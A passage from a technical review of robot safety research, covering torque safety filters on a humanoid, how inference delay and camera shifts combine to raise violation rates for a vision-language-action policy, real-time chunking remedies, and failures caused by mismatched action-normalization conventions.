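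The H1 accepts only position commands, so as a last step the software solves the torque formula backwards for the position target that produces the chosen torque. For the hip joint in the earlier example, stationary and 0.8 rad from the policy's target, the filter would send a target 0.67 rad away. The robot's controller would then command 100 N·m instead of 120.

The filter also needs the external torques on the robot to relate accelerations to joint torques. The H1 has no force sensors, so the software estimates the external torques from the joint encoders and the body's motion sensor by comparing the robot's motion with the model's prediction. The estimate combines ground contact, pushes and model errors into one figure. The software has to smooth out sensor noise, which makes the estimate lag behind the real forces.

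A wrong estimate means that the joints accelerate differently from what the filter calculated. If the difference never exceeds δ (delta), the speed margin at time t satisfies

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−λt) − (δ/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

A joint that starts within its speed limit can therefore exceed it by at most δ/λ, which is 0.5 rad/s for λ = 10 and an unexplained acceleration δ of 5 rad/s². The excess in position scales with 4δ/λ², or 0.2 rad for the same values. A larger λ reduces both excesses, but it also lets the joint approach its limit faster, which requires harder braking near the limit. The bound does not cover balance, so a robot can fall even if every joint stays within its limits.

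### What the filter changed

Muraccioli and colleagues tested two versions of the filter. TorqueTask stays as close as possible to the policy's torques, while FDTask stays as close as possible to the accelerations those torques would cause, so it depends more on the model. In simulation, where the model matches the robot, both removed every violation. On the real H1, TorqueTask reduced total violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second, and FDTask reduced them to 1.32.

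All the remaining violations were in joint speed. The policy alone broke speed limits 1.05 times a second, or about 63 times a minute. TorqueTask lowered that rate by about a quarter, to roughly 48 a minute, and FDTask raised it by about a quarter, to roughly 79. Each was run only once, so these differences might not repeat. The researchers suspect that lag in the disturbance estimate contributes to the violations when a foot hits the ground. Nearly all of the 92% reduction in violations that they report for TorqueTask comes from torque violations, which clipping the command at the limit would also have eliminated.

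Clipping the torque does not keep the robot within its other limits, as a simulated test with high commanded speeds shows. The test used a policy trained with smaller margins between the ankles and ran each controller from the same 200 starting conditions. A run ended when the robot fell, broke a limit by more than a small tolerance, or reached 60 seconds. With the policy alone, 84% of runs ended at a joint limit and 16% in a self-collision, after a median of 2.59 s. Clipping the torque left these results unchanged. With either version of the filter, every run ended in a fall rather than a violation, after a median of 2.96 s for FDTask and 3.10 s for TorqueTask.

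The study describes this as an improvement in survival of about 20%. But when the researchers let the unfiltered policy continue after violations, it stayed upright about as long as the filtered one. The filtered policy's longer times therefore come from the rule that ended a run at the first violation. The filter protects the joints, which matters on an expensive robot, but it does not prevent falls. A success score alone would have revealed the problem in this test, since the robot fell within a few seconds.

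### When no action satisfies every limit

The filter's optimisation has no solution when no action meets all the constraints. This happens, for example, if the position condition requires a joint to brake at 15 rad/s² but the motor, at full torque, can brake it at only 10 rad/s².

Limited torque often causes conflicts between constraints. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves, for a class of systems, that upper and lower limits on the same quantities can always be met together if the control input is unbounded. That guarantee no longer holds when the input is bounded, and *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) notes that a larger input range enlarges the set of states in which a solution exists. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear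 Systems* (2026) points out that showing each constraint can be met separately does not establish that all can be met at once, so engineers also have to check them jointly.

On the simulated H1, this problem appeared only on uneven ground. The terrain consisted of randomly tilted boxes, which the policy had not encountered in training, although it had practised on other rough ground. The constraints could not all be satisfied at once at a rate of about 5% with TorqueTask and 11% with FDTask. A developer who tested the filter only on flat ground would have seen none of these cases.

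The researchers tried two fallbacks for when the filter has no solution. One replaces the policy's command with pure damping, a torque that opposes each joint's motion, until a solution exists again. The other temporarily returns control to the policy but clips its torque. Neither resembles the proven baseline controller of a Simplex system. Damping slows the joints but does not actively keep the robot upright, and the second fallback relies on the same policy whose commands the filter was meant to correct. The guarantees do not apply while either fallback is active.

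Survival time differed little between controllers. The median was 10 to 11 s for each, and the paired differences were under 0.35 s. The filter did change how runs ended. With the unfiltered policy, 79% of runs ended in a joint violation, while 42% to 53% of the filtered runs ended in a fall. With damping, every run that did not end in a fall ended in a broken limit, since only the version that restores the policy ever reached the 60-second time limit.

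A common alternative is to use slack variables, which let the optimisation break a constraint in return for a penalty. A solution then always exists, but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains that the resulting action may be unsafe. Muraccioli and colleagues also suggest ranking the constraints, so that the filter breaks a speed or torque limit before it allows a collision. They have not tested either option.

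### Evidence from other filters

Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026), in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, found a similar pattern on another humanoid, the Unitree G1. In simulation, they tested two existing policies that make the robot copy a reference motion, using motions in which the arms cross. Under each policy, the robot collided with itself in about 37% of frames. The researchers chose these motions to provoke collisions, so the figure does not represent ordinary use.

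Correcting the reference motion before it reached the policy lowered the figure to about 8%. Some collisions remained because the robot overshot the corrected motion. Filtering the torques after the policy lowered the figure to 0.35% for one policy and 1.24% for the other, and using both corrections lowered it to 0.02% or less. A different constraint, tested on the real G1, required the robot's hand to stay above a table. The torque filter alone allowed small violations of this constraint, especially when the hand moved fast. On the H1, too, a filter that worked in simulation allowed some violations on the real robot.

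Morton and colleagues also describe failures that a better model would not prevent, because a barrier condition constrains only the next instant. When their simulated robot walks toward a bar at head height, it can avoid the bar at first by ducking forward or leaning back, but leaning back makes it unstable. In another case, an obstacle moves toward a standing robot while the filter assumes that both feet stay planted, and no permitted motion avoids a collision. They add that a torque filter can put the policy in situations unlike those in its training, though they have not yet measured this effect. *CBF-RL* (2025) applies the barrier conditions during training so that the policy does not depend on a filter at runtime.

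In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) look further ahead by simulating a quadruped's next five footsteps under its policy. If the simulation predicts a collision, their filter searches for safer footholds. They argue that barrier functions are hard to construct for legged robots because the feet keep making and breaking contact, and a contact missing from the model can invalidate the guarantee. On a cluttered simulated course, their robot touched obstacles less often than one with a barrier-function filter. The comparison somewhat favours their method because the barrier-function filter modelled the quadruped as a unicycle. Their filter needs the position of every obstacle in advance, and it penalises collisions heavily but can still choose a path that includes one. It replans only three times a second, which is fast enough to redirect a footstep but far too slow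 to stop a torque peak.

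## Inference delay that is harmless until the camera moves

The safety filter on the H1 humanoid takes about 0.35 ms to compute a command, but a VLA takes far longer. Liu and Thapa Magar report that π0.5 takes 221 ms to compute one action chunk on an RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card. In their simulations, a 400 ms delay made little difference when the camera stayed in its training position, but it raised the share of unsafe runs from 21.5% to 58.5% when the camera was turned by 60 degrees.

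### How old an action is when the robot executes it

A robot can stop after each stretch of motion and wait for the next chunk, or it can keep executing the old chunk while the network computes a new one. This experiment uses the second method, called asynchronous execution, which avoids the pauses.

The control loop runs at 20 Hz, so a step lasts 50 ms. Each chunk contains 50 actions, enough for 2.5 s, but the policy takes a new observation every 10 steps (0.5 s). A 400 ms delay lasts eight steps. The table follows the chunk that the network computes from the image taken at 0.50 s.

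| Time | What happens | Age of the action being executed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 s | The camera records the image and the network starts computing. The robot continues with the previous chunk. | 500 ms |
| 0.85 s | The robot executes its last action from the previous chunk. | 850 ms |
| 0.90 s | The new chunk is ready. The robot skips the first eight actions, whose time has passed, and starts with the ninth. | 400 ms |
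| 1.00 s | The camera records the next image. | 500 ms |
| 1.35 s | The robot executes its last action from this chunk, the eighteenth. | 850 ms |
| 1.40 s | The next chunk takes over. | 400 ms |

The actions are between 400 and 850 ms old, 625 ms on average. Without delay, they would be between 0 and 450 ms old, 225 ms on average.

An action computed from an old image can still be correct. The network predicts the ninth action for 400 ms after the image, which is exactly when the robot executes it. But that prediction depends on the robot first executing the other eight actions of the same chunk, and the robot executed eight actions from the previous chunk instead. This makes no difference if the two chunks agree and nothing else in the scene moves. If the old chunk goes left around a bowl and the new one goes right, the robot starts the new plan from the wrong place. *Real-Time Robot Execution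 with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this mismatch from the sudden jump in commands when the robot switches chunks, and argues that earlier work had dealt only with the jump.

A delay might matter more after the camera moves because successive action chunks, which should mostly agree from a familiar viewpoint, may then keep switching between plans.

### Four camera angles and five delays

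Liu and Thapa Magar used the ten tasks of LIBERO-Spatial, one of the four LIBERO suites. In each task, the robot has to pick up a black bowl from a different starting position and put it on a plate. The policy was a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO demonstrations, which all show the table from one camera position and contain no delay. It receives images from a camera facing the table and another on the robot's wrist. The researchers moved only the first camera, swinging it around the table by 30, 45 or 60 degrees while keeping it pointed at the same spot.

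The simulator pauses during computation, so the researchers imitated a delay by holding back each new chunk for the chosen time while the previous one kept running. They ran the same 200 episodes (20 starting states for each task) with every combination of the four camera angles and delays of 0, 50, 100, 200 and 400 ms, for a total of 4,000 runs. They also reused the random numbers from which the policy generates its actions for each episode, so two runs of an episode differ only in camera angle and delay.

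A run counted as a violation if the robot moved an uninvolved object by more than 2 cm, or pressed on such an object, the furniture or the table with more than 150 N. The force limit is about 1.5 times the largest force in a set of normal calibration runs. Objects that touched the bowl or plate at the start, such as a stove under the bowl, did not count.

Each cell of the next table gives the success rate followed by the violation rate, in percent.

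| Camera angle | No delay | 50 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.0 / 4.5 | 96.0 / 5.5 | 97.5 / 3.5 | 94.5 / 4.0 | 91.5 / 8.0 |
| 30° | 89.0 / 7.5 | 87.0 / 4.5 | 83.0 / 5.0 | 72.0 / 8.0 | 45.0 / 17.5 |
| 45° | 76.0 / 6.0 | 69.0 / 8.5 | 59.0 / 10.5 | 46.5 / 13.5 | 22.5 / 35.5 |
| 60° | 57.5 / 21.5 | 46.5 / 23.0 | 42.0 / 28.5 | 27.0 / 37.5 | 6.0 / 58.5 |

To measure how much worse the combination is than its parts, the researchers compute an interaction from four violation rates:

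interaction = R(both) − R(camera only) − R(delay only) + R(neither)

At 60 degrees and 400 ms, this gives

0.585 − 0.215 − 0.080 + 0.045 = 0.335

The camera shift alone raises the rate of unsafe runs from the nominal 4.5% to 21.5%, and the delay alone raises it to 8%. If the two effects were additive, 25% of runs would be unsafe with both. The actual rate is 33.5 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 43 points. It is also higher than if the effects multiplied, since the delay raises the nominal rate by a factor of about 1.8, which would take 21.5% only to about 38%.

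In one episode, the robot has to pick up a bowl next to a ramekin. It succeeds safely with either the delay or the camera shift alone. With both, the arm sweeps across the table, knocks a second bowl 19 cm and presses on the table with 201 N.

The interaction at 60 degrees and 400 ms is positive in all ten tasks and ranges from 5 to 70 points. Of the twelve combinations of a moved camera and a delay, only the six with an angle of at least 45 degrees and a delay of at least 100 ms show a clearly positive interaction. The analysis does not correct for making twelve comparisons, but chance would be unlikely to put all six in one corner of the grid, and the same six remain significant when the analysis resamples whole tasks instead of single episodes.

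Smaller camera shifts were less dangerous. With a 30-degree shift and a 200 ms delay, which is close to the actual computing time on the graphics card, the violation rate was 8.0%, compared with 7.5% without delay. The success rate fell from 89% to 72%, so the robot failed more often with almost no increase in violations. At 60 degrees, a 200 ms delay was enough to produce an interaction of 16.5 points.

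### What a tester would have noticed

Tests that vary only the delay and keep the camera at its training viewpoint do not reveal this weakness, because the policy still succeeds in more than nine out of ten runs at 400 ms.

When testers moved the camera in this experiment, the success rate was an earlier sign of trouble than the violation rate. At 45 degrees without delay, success had already fallen by 21 points, while violations had risen by only 1.5.

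The success rate does not show how the robot fails, because an arm that stops short of the bowl gets the same zero as one that sweeps across the table. When the delay increased from zero to 400 ms, the share of failed runs with a violation rose from 17% to 43% at 45 degrees and from 44% to 62% at 60 degrees. At 30 degrees it fell from 32% to 23%, so delay does not always make failures more dangerous.

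### Why the combination is worse than its parts

Liu and Thapa Magar explain that camera movement and inference delay interact because both use up the same safety margin. If the moved camera makes the hand pass 3 cm too close to a neighbouring bowl and the delay adds another 2 cm of error, a 4 cm gap is enough for either error alone but not for both.

Episodes differ in how much error they can tolerate before a violation. Let F(u) be the share of episodes in which an error of size u causes a violation. If F gets steeper as u grows, the camera and delay errors together cause more violations than the sum of what each causes alone. For example, suppose F(u) = u², the camera error is 0.4 and the delay error is 0.2. The camera error alone causes violations in 16% of episodes and the delay error alone in 4%, but together they cause violations in 0.6² = 36%, 16 points more than the sum. F usually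 gets steeper while violations are rare, because few episodes start close to a violation. It must flatten eventually because it cannot exceed 100%.

The researchers also suggest that the camera shift makes the policy's plans less stable, which makes the delay itself more harmful. The violation rates partly support this. If the margins were normally distributed, the 400 ms delay would have to use up more than three times as much margin at 60 degrees as at the training viewpoint. But a different distribution could fit the same rates with the delay using up the same margin at both viewpoints, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

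The researchers measured instability by comparing each new chunk with the previous one over the steps that both cover. Without delay, the average disagreement rose from about 0.6 at the training viewpoint to 1.3 at 60 degrees, in the policy's own action units. Delay did the most harm at the viewpoints with the most disagreement.

This measure did not identify which episodes were at risk, which would have been useful because a robot can compute it while running. The researchers split the episodes at each viewpoint into three groups by their disagreement without delay. Averaged over the viewpoints, a 400 ms delay raised the violation rate by 16 points in the most stable group, 25 in the middle group and 19 in the least stable group.

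Part of this could be a ceiling effect. At 60 degrees, many of the least stable episodes had probably already failed or broken a limit without the delay, so the delay could make few more of them unsafe. But at 45 degrees, where only 6% of runs were unsafe without delay, the increases were similar, at 30, 26 and 33 points. A monitor that tracked only disagreement between chunks would therefore miss many of the runs that a delay makes unsafe.

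### How far the result reaches

These results come from one policy on one suite of closely related simulated tasks. The researchers emulated the delay and held it constant within each run, whereas a real computer also produces irregular delays and occasional long stalls. A 60-degree camera shift is much larger than most accidental knocks would cause, though a careless reinstallation could come close. The researchers plan to repeat the experiment on real hardware by capping the graphics card's power.

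The scene was also static. When Wen and colleagues tested with a moving target, a 100 ms delay reduced success even without a camera shift.

### Two very different rates of unsafe success

Unsafe successes did not become more common with camera shift and delay, contrary to what Liu and Thapa Magar predicted before the experiment. In every combination, between 0.5% and 5% of runs succeeded unsafely. However, successes overall became much rarer, so the unsafe share of successes rose in some combinations, from 2.6% under nominal conditions to 11.1% at 45 degrees and 400 ms, though the latter figure represents only five of 45 successes.

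*SafeVLA-Bench* reports unsafe successes in 23.5% of 200 runs with π0.5, compared with 2.5% of the 200 nominal runs in the delay experiment. Both used the same ten tasks, and their success rates were nearly the same, at 99.0% and 97.0%.

The benchmark counts a violation when an object moves more than 5 mm, but the delay experiment ignores any movement below 2 cm, so it would not count a bowl that the robot nudged by 1 cm. Movements over 5 mm made up about 98% of the violations in the benchmark's unsafe successes on this suite. The other 2% were force violations. The force limits cannot explain the gap, because they made up so few of the violations and the delay experiment's limit is stricter, at 150 N instead of 200 N.

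The looser limit must explain some of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. When *SafeVLA-Bench* rescored its LIBERO runs with a 10 mm limit, the average rate of unsafe success across all policies and suites fell from 17.9% to 15.8%. With a 50 mm limit, it fell to 11.8%. So in about two-thirds of the runs that no longer counted as unsafe successes at 50 mm, something had moved by more than 10 mm. These averages cover many other policies and tasks, so they do not show what a 2 cm limit would do for π0.5 on this suite.

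The two studies also monitor different objects. The delay experiment excludes the plate, which it treats as part of the task, and whatever supports the bowl. In an example record for a LIBERO-Spatial task, *SafeVLA-Bench* labels the plate a bystander. If its scoring follows that example, a robot that shifts the plate slightly while setting down the bowl commits a violation in *SafeVLA-Bench* but not in the delay experiment. Every task in the suite ends with the bowl on the plate, so this difference could matter a great deal.

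The rate varies even within *SafeVLA-Bench*. In its training study, which used different starting states and a different time limit, π0.5 began with 14.5% unsafe successes. The 9-point difference from the paper's other rate is more than two-fifths of the gap between the two studies. They may also have used different fine-tuned versions of π0.5.

The displacement limit and the list of excluded objects are the most likely main causes, but nobody has separated their effects. Scoring one set of runs under both definitions would separate them. The 33.5-point interaction also depends on the limits in the delay experiment, because a 5 mm limit would probably have raised the nominal violation rate and could have increased or decreased the contrast.

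### Fixing the committed actions and generating the rest

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) illustrates a problem with asynchronous execution using a robot that is about to pass over an obstacle. While the robot moves, the network computes a new action chunk that passes under the obstacle. Either plan is good, but switching between them midway makes the robot jerk violently. Averaging the two plans gives a smoother motion that may lead straight into the obstacle.

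Their method, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one. It works with policies that generate a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them over a few passes through the network. Image generators work in the same way, and they can fill in a missing part of a picture so that it matches the rest. Real-time chunking treats the new chunk as such a picture. During each pass, it pulls the new actions toward those of the previous chunk, with a different strength for each part:

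1. The robot will execute some actions of the previous chunk before the new one is ready. The method fixes these at full weight.
2. For later actions that the previous chunk also covers, the weight falls gradually to zero, so the new observation can change them.
3. At the end of the new chunk, the previous one has no actions left, and the policy generates these freely.

With the timing in the delay experiment, the method would fix the first eight actions, guide the next 32 and leave the last ten free. The robot executes the ninth to eighteenth actions. The published formula gives those actions weights that fall from 0.92 to 0.41, so the old plan would still strongly influence everything the robot does.

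The first tests used twelve simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, with random noise added to the actions. The method performed better under delay than the alternatives, and averaging did badly even without delay. The next tests ran π0.5 on a real two-armed robot, on six tasks that included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. Each method had ten attempts per task at each delay it could handle, for a total of 480 attempts and 28 hours of robot time.

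With real-time chunking, the network took 97 ms to compute each chunk of actions, and the connection to a remote computer added 10 to 20 ms. Adding another 100 or 200 ms of delay did not reduce the robot's throughput, which combines how much of a task it completes with how long it takes. A robot that paused for each new chunk became steadily slower as the delay grew.

Two versions of the averaging method, known as temporal ensembling, worked at the original delay. With 100 or 200 ms added, neither could run at all because the arms oscillated strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop, even though nobody had moved a camera or pushed the robot. The arms probably oscillated because corrections based on old positions arrived too late and overshot, as is common with delayed feedback. Tests at the original delay had not revealed how little additional delay the method could tolerate.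 This failure was at least obvious once it happened, and the stop worked.

### Training the policy to expect a delay

Real-time chunking adds computation, which lengthens the delay it is meant to hide. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) move this work into training. They pick a random delay for each training example, show the network the actions the robot would already have committed to, and train it to generate only the rest. On a real robot, this cut the total delay from 135 to 108 ms. In the simulated tasks, their version did better than the original at delays of two steps or more. On two real tasks, building a cardboard box and making espresso, the two versions performed about equally well.

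Engineers have to choose the range of delays before training. The real-robot version was trained on delays of up to 200 ms, so a delay of 400 ms would have been outside that range. An overheating processor could slow inference enough to exceed the range such a policy was trained on.

Wang and colleagues also train with random delays and leave out of the training signal any actions the robot would never execute. They gradually replace the recorded human actions in the training input with the policy's own predictions, so it learns to continue from its own imperfect plans. They report higher completion rates under varying delays, with no extra computing time when the robot runs.

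These methods all learn from demonstrations, whereas *Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning on the robot itself. It leaves the large policy unchanged and trains a small network to choose the random numbers from which the large policy generates each chunk. The small network also receives the actions that the robot will carry out during the computation and a newer observation. The newer observation can be used because the large policy processes the images before it needs the random numbers. On the real robot, the second observation came about 50 ms after the first.

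The experiments covered three two-armed tasks: plugging in a power connector, putting a shoe in a bag and positioning a bag. After 100 to 125 practice attempts, success rose from about 40% to nearly 100%. Reinforcement learning without the extra information struggled to reach 80% on two of the three tasks in the same time. The policy was practising the tasks as well as learning to handle the delay, so the full gain from 40% does not measure the effect of delay. The comparison between training with and without the extra information is more informative. The newer observation made a clear difference only in bag positioning, and the list of committed actions was enough for the other two tasks.

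They also prove a limit on how much performance the delay can cost a policy that learns in this way:

loss ≤ ω / (1 − γ^(k − d))

Here k is the chunk length, d is the delay in steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. ω is the most that even an ideal policy can lose by having to choose its next chunk d steps early. It may be close to zero in a calm scene, but it can be large if an event during those d steps could change what the robot should do. The proof therefore guarantees little about disturbances that arrive while the network is computing.

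### Whether the remedies work with a moved camera

The main experiments on real-time chunking, its training-time version and the reinforcement learning method measure success and speed under delay. They do not test a moved camera or count safety violations. They show that a robot can tolerate much more delay than a simple asynchronous scheme allows, but not whether it can still do so when it misjudges what it sees.

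Real-time chunking should prevent some of the sudden motions that knock things over, because it makes the transition between chunks smoother. But it also ties the robot to its previous plan, which is more likely to be wrong from an unfamiliar viewpoint. Zhu and colleagues note that even in ordinary conditions, forcing the robot to play out old actions may make it less reactive. The newer observation their method uses helps if an obstacle moves during the computation, but if the camera itself has moved, the newer image is as misleading as the older one.

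Liu and Thapa Magar expect training with varied viewpoints to reduce the harm from the camera shift, and methods such as real-time chunking to reduce the harm from delay. They doubt that either would remove the interaction, because two small errors can still add up to more than the margin. In the example with F(u) = u², halving both errors reduces the excess from 16 points to 4. They point out that repeating their 20 combinations with a retrained policy would test for such an improvement directly.

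Two simpler measures follow from their existing results. One is faster hardware, since cutting the delay from 400 to 100 ms at 60 degrees lowers the violation rate from 58.5% to 28.5%. The other is to stop the robot while it computes. In a scene where nothing else moves, that should bring the rate close to the no-delay figure of 21.5%. However, with a 400 ms pause after every 0.5 s of motion, each task would take 1.8 times as long. Neither measure gets the rate below 21.5%, because the moved camera causes those violations even without delay.

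## The same network with different action conventions

A robot can fail because the software after the network misinterprets the network's output, even when neither the world nor the network has changed. This differs from a moved camera, which gives the network a misleading image, and from a delay, which makes the robot act on an old one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists the conventions that give an output its physical meaning: reference frame, scale, timing, and the rule for updating the target. All of them have to match between training and deployment.

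### What counts as the policy

Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, argues that a network's weights do not fully specify a robot's policy. Tai defines the executable policy as the network together with the processing of its images and instructions, the representation of its actions, the rescaling of those actions into physical values, and the controller's conventions, such as the control rate and whether 1 opens or closes the gripper. Two deployments have the same executable policy only if they issue the same physical actions after every possible history of observations. If the policy involves chance, the probabilities of those actions must match.

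The experiments concern the rescaling of actions. Training software usually converts every dimension of an action to a common range, because a rotation and a hand movement differ in size. The robot's software reverses the conversion, and for this it needs the original range of each dimension, which engineers compute from the training data. *VLA Foundry* (2026), a training framework, saves these statistics in a separate file beside the dataset, so an engineer can load a network with the wrong statistics file.

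In Tai's version, the rescaling is

physical action = low + z × (high − low)

Here z is the network's output, and low and high are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that dimension in the training data. An output of 0 gives the low value and an output of 1 gives the high one. With a range of −1 to 1, an output of 0.5 becomes −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0. With a range of −0.6 to 1.0, the same output becomes −0.6 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.2. In the robosuite configuration described earlier, where 1 means 5 cm, an action of 0.2 gives the hand a target 1 cm away when it should have stayed still.

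Subtracting the correct action from the wrong one gives the mismatch for any output:

error = (low_wrong − low_right) + z × (width_wrong − width_right)

The width of a range is its high value minus its low one. In the example, the error is 0.4 − 0.4z. It shrinks from 0.4 at z = 0 to zero at z = 1 and never changes sign, so it always pushes the hand to the same side. No single command looks suspicious, since 0.2 is well within the limits.

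Even with the right file, the software will scale actions incorrectly if it assumes a different normalized range. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) describes scaling to fixed intervals such as −1 to 1. A value of 0.5 is three-quarters of the way up that range instead of halfway, as it would be in a range of 0 to 1.

A safety filter helps here only if it checks the command after rescaling. A filter that predicted the motion from the network's output and the intended statistics would expect the robot to stay still and approve the command, but the robot would move.

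### Replaying demonstrations with the wrong statistics

Tai took 30 recorded demonstrations from each of the four LIBERO suites and normalized their actions with the correct statistics. The software then converted the actions back with either the correct statistics or those of a related dataset, and replayed them in the simulator from the recorded starting state. Only demonstrations that succeeded with the correct statistics counted, so the baseline success rate is 100% by construction. For each suite, Tai tried three or four wrong statistics files that an engineer might pick by mistake.

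| LIBERO suite | Correct statistics | Most harmful wrong file | Least harmful wrong file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 28/28 | 2/28 | 8/28 |
| Spatial | 26/26 | 0/26 | 4/26 |
| Object | 28/28 | 0/28 | 0/28 |
| Long | 23/23 | 0/23 | 1/23 |

The Long suite's statistics did the most harm on Goal and Spatial. Tai also blended them with the correct statistics. On Goal, successes fell from 28 to 17 when the blend was one-quarter Long, to 7 at half and to 0 at three-quarters, then rose to 2 with the Long statistics alone. On Spatial, a blend that was one-quarter Long left 9 of 26 successes. The gripper cannot explain the failures, because none of the substitutions changed its commands.

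Tai replayed fixed actions instead of running a network, to isolate the effect of the statistics from any mistakes a network might make. But a replay cannot correct its errors, so they accumulate. A policy with a camera might correct the hand's drift, or the drift might produce images unlike any in its training. The replays show that the wrong file is enough to ruin a motion that would have worked, but not how often a running policy would fail.

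### Checking before the robot moves

Engineers can calculate the mismatch from the two sets of statistics and some typical actions, without running the network or a simulator. Tai's check normalizes a sample of actions with the intended statistics, converts them back with each set, and measures how far apart the results are. For the Long statistics on Goal, the average distance was 0.199 across the six dimensions that move the hand.

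How far a mismatch displaces the actions is a poor basis for deciding whether to tolerate it. Tai reports the share of actions displaced by more than 0.20 but warns that this value is not a safety limit. When the Goal suite ran with statistics from a mixed dataset, only 0.3% of the sampled actions were displaced by more than 0.20, yet 23 of 28 replays failed. Among the Goal replays with an average displacement below 0.05, 29% still failed. The sensible rule is to block any deployment whose statistics differ from the intended ones, which can be checked by comparing fingerprints of the two files. Tai proposes recording such a fingerprint with every deployment, along with the gripper convention, the control rate and the other settings that affect the motion.

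The records have to be precise because "joint position control" can correctly describe very different interfaces. Sangwan and Zhang (2026) compared several in *Same Label, Different Interface*. A full output of 1 commands the first joint to move about 0.035 rad in one interface and 2.9 rad in another. Both use a stiffness of 80 N·m/rad, so a sustained full output to a stationary joint corresponds to about 2.8 N·m in the first and 232 N·m in the second, far above the joint's limit of 87 N·m. Changing the scale changed median success by 65 to 100 percentage points, depending on the task. However, the researchers trained new policies for each interface and chose the large scale to illustrate the problem, so these results do not measure what happens to an existing network when the scale changes.

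Tai's check also works only if someone knows the intended statistics. In *ActionABI*, Attri audited 35 public robot datasets and found at least five conventions for the gripper alone. The value 1 means open in the documentation of one family of datasets and closed in that of another. Fifteen datasets from a large shared collection had lost the names of their action channels in conversion to a newer format.

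### When the convention is hidden

*ActionShift* (Attri, 2026) is a benchmark for running policies whose action convention is unknown. The policies pick up, push, pull or stack cubes in simulation. Attri inserted software between each policy and the robot. This software can change seven things: the order of the axes, their signs, their scale, the reference frame, the gripper convention, the delay, and whether a command specifies a small step or an absolute position. The networks and the physics stayed the same.

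With the original interface, the four policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of runs. Under a hidden convention, success fell to between 0% and 0.7%. When a controller received the convention and converted each action to match, success on the picking and pushing tasks returned to at least 99.5%. Policies trained by imitation failed in the same way as those trained by reinforcement learning.

Each hidden convention combined several changes, so these figures do not show which change caused the failures. The original version also did not test the reference frame, because the two frames it offered were identical. Attri later added a rotation between them, and success was again zero when the convention was hidden.

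A robot can sometimes work out the convention by making small test movements and observing the results. With six test movements and a list of nine candidate conventions, success on the picking task recovered to 98.7%. Networks that had to infer the convention without a list had almost no success. The test movements carry some risk because the robot makes them before anyone knows which way it will move.

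Delay was a different problem. When commands took effect two to four steps late, the policies mostly failed even with the convention known:

| Task | Original interface | Convention known, 2–4 steps of delay | Policy trained for delay, convention known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 100% | 2.7% | 52.8% |
| Push | 100% | 15.3% | 41.5% |
| Pull | 100% | 32.2% | not reported |
| Stack | 98% | 0% | not reported |

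A correctly converted action can still arrive late. The policies meant to handle delay were trained with random delays and received their last four commands as input, so they could account for commands that had not yet taken effect. They recovered only part of the performance lost to delay, and a four-step delay remained the hardest. In the camera experiment, π0.5 handled a 400 ms delay much better at its training viewpoint, probably because it can skip late actions.

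### How far to trust these results

Both Tai's study and *ActionShift* are single-author preprints without hardware tests. They mainly measure drops in task success, which do not show whether the arm hit anything. Every *ActionShift* run had checks on action bounds, workspace and collisions, but Attri gives no violation rates for the failed runs. Neither study reports contact forces or damage.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *vla-eval*, found similar collapses by accident while reproducing published scores for VLAs in simulation. Confusing absolute positions with small steps gave 0% success. Both are valid lists of seven numbers, so a format check cannot distinguish them. On the input side, reading the robot's state from the wrong source cut one model's success from 97.8% to 42%.

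Malladi, Sangwan and colleagues (2026), in *The Robot Is Not Its Description*, tested networks that control simulated robots with many different bodies and take a description of each body as input. They rewrote the descriptions without changing the robots, for example by reversing which direction counts as positive for a joint. The software converts both the angle readings and the torque commands, so a conventional controller built from the new description would behave as before, but the network still responds as if the old signs applied.

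When the action convention changed, the average reward for walking fell from 4,030.6 to 51.6. It was 1,489.6 on robots with bodies new to the networks, so describing a familiar robot differently lowered the reward more than switching to an unfamiliar one. Reversing joint directions alone left 3.6% of the original performance, while changing which angle counts as zero left 97.7%. Converting the numbers back to the old convention restored the original results exactly. Training with randomly reversed joint directions raised the performance retained under such reversals to 80.6%.

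In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), all 30 trials on a real robot failed when its joint angles were measured from the wrong zero at run time. This is compatible with the 97.7% because the simulated networks commanded torques, which do not depend on where the zero is. An arm that moves to commanded angles would end up in the wrong place. With a 3-degree offset at the shoulder, for example, a hand 80 cm away would miss by about 4 cm. The result confirms that an interface fault can disable a working policy on hardware, but it too measures only task success.

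### Whether this is only a configuration error

Tai argues that a setting that changes the robot's physical actions is part of the policy, and that engineers can detect a mismatched setting before anything fails. This is a reply to the objection that somebody loaded the wrong file, and that any machine fails when configured wrongly.

The reply depends partly on how one defines the policy, but loading the wrong statistics is a configuration error under any definition, and correcting the file removes the problem. These experiments therefore show little about how robust a network is when its interface is correct. But Tai is right that a safety test covers the network together with its statistics. If engineers deploy the same weights with different statistics, their test results no longer describe the system in use. The mistake is also easy to make. *XPolicyLab* (2026), a shared standard for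 connecting policies to robots, warns that engineers who rewrite the connection for each new robot often change the channel order or gripper scaling without noticing.

A tester can detect a wrong action convention without introducing a disturbance, because the deployed system will have near-zero success on its usual tasks even under nominal conditions. Tests miss the fault only if they use a different interface from the one on the robot, and even then comparing the two configurations would reveal it.

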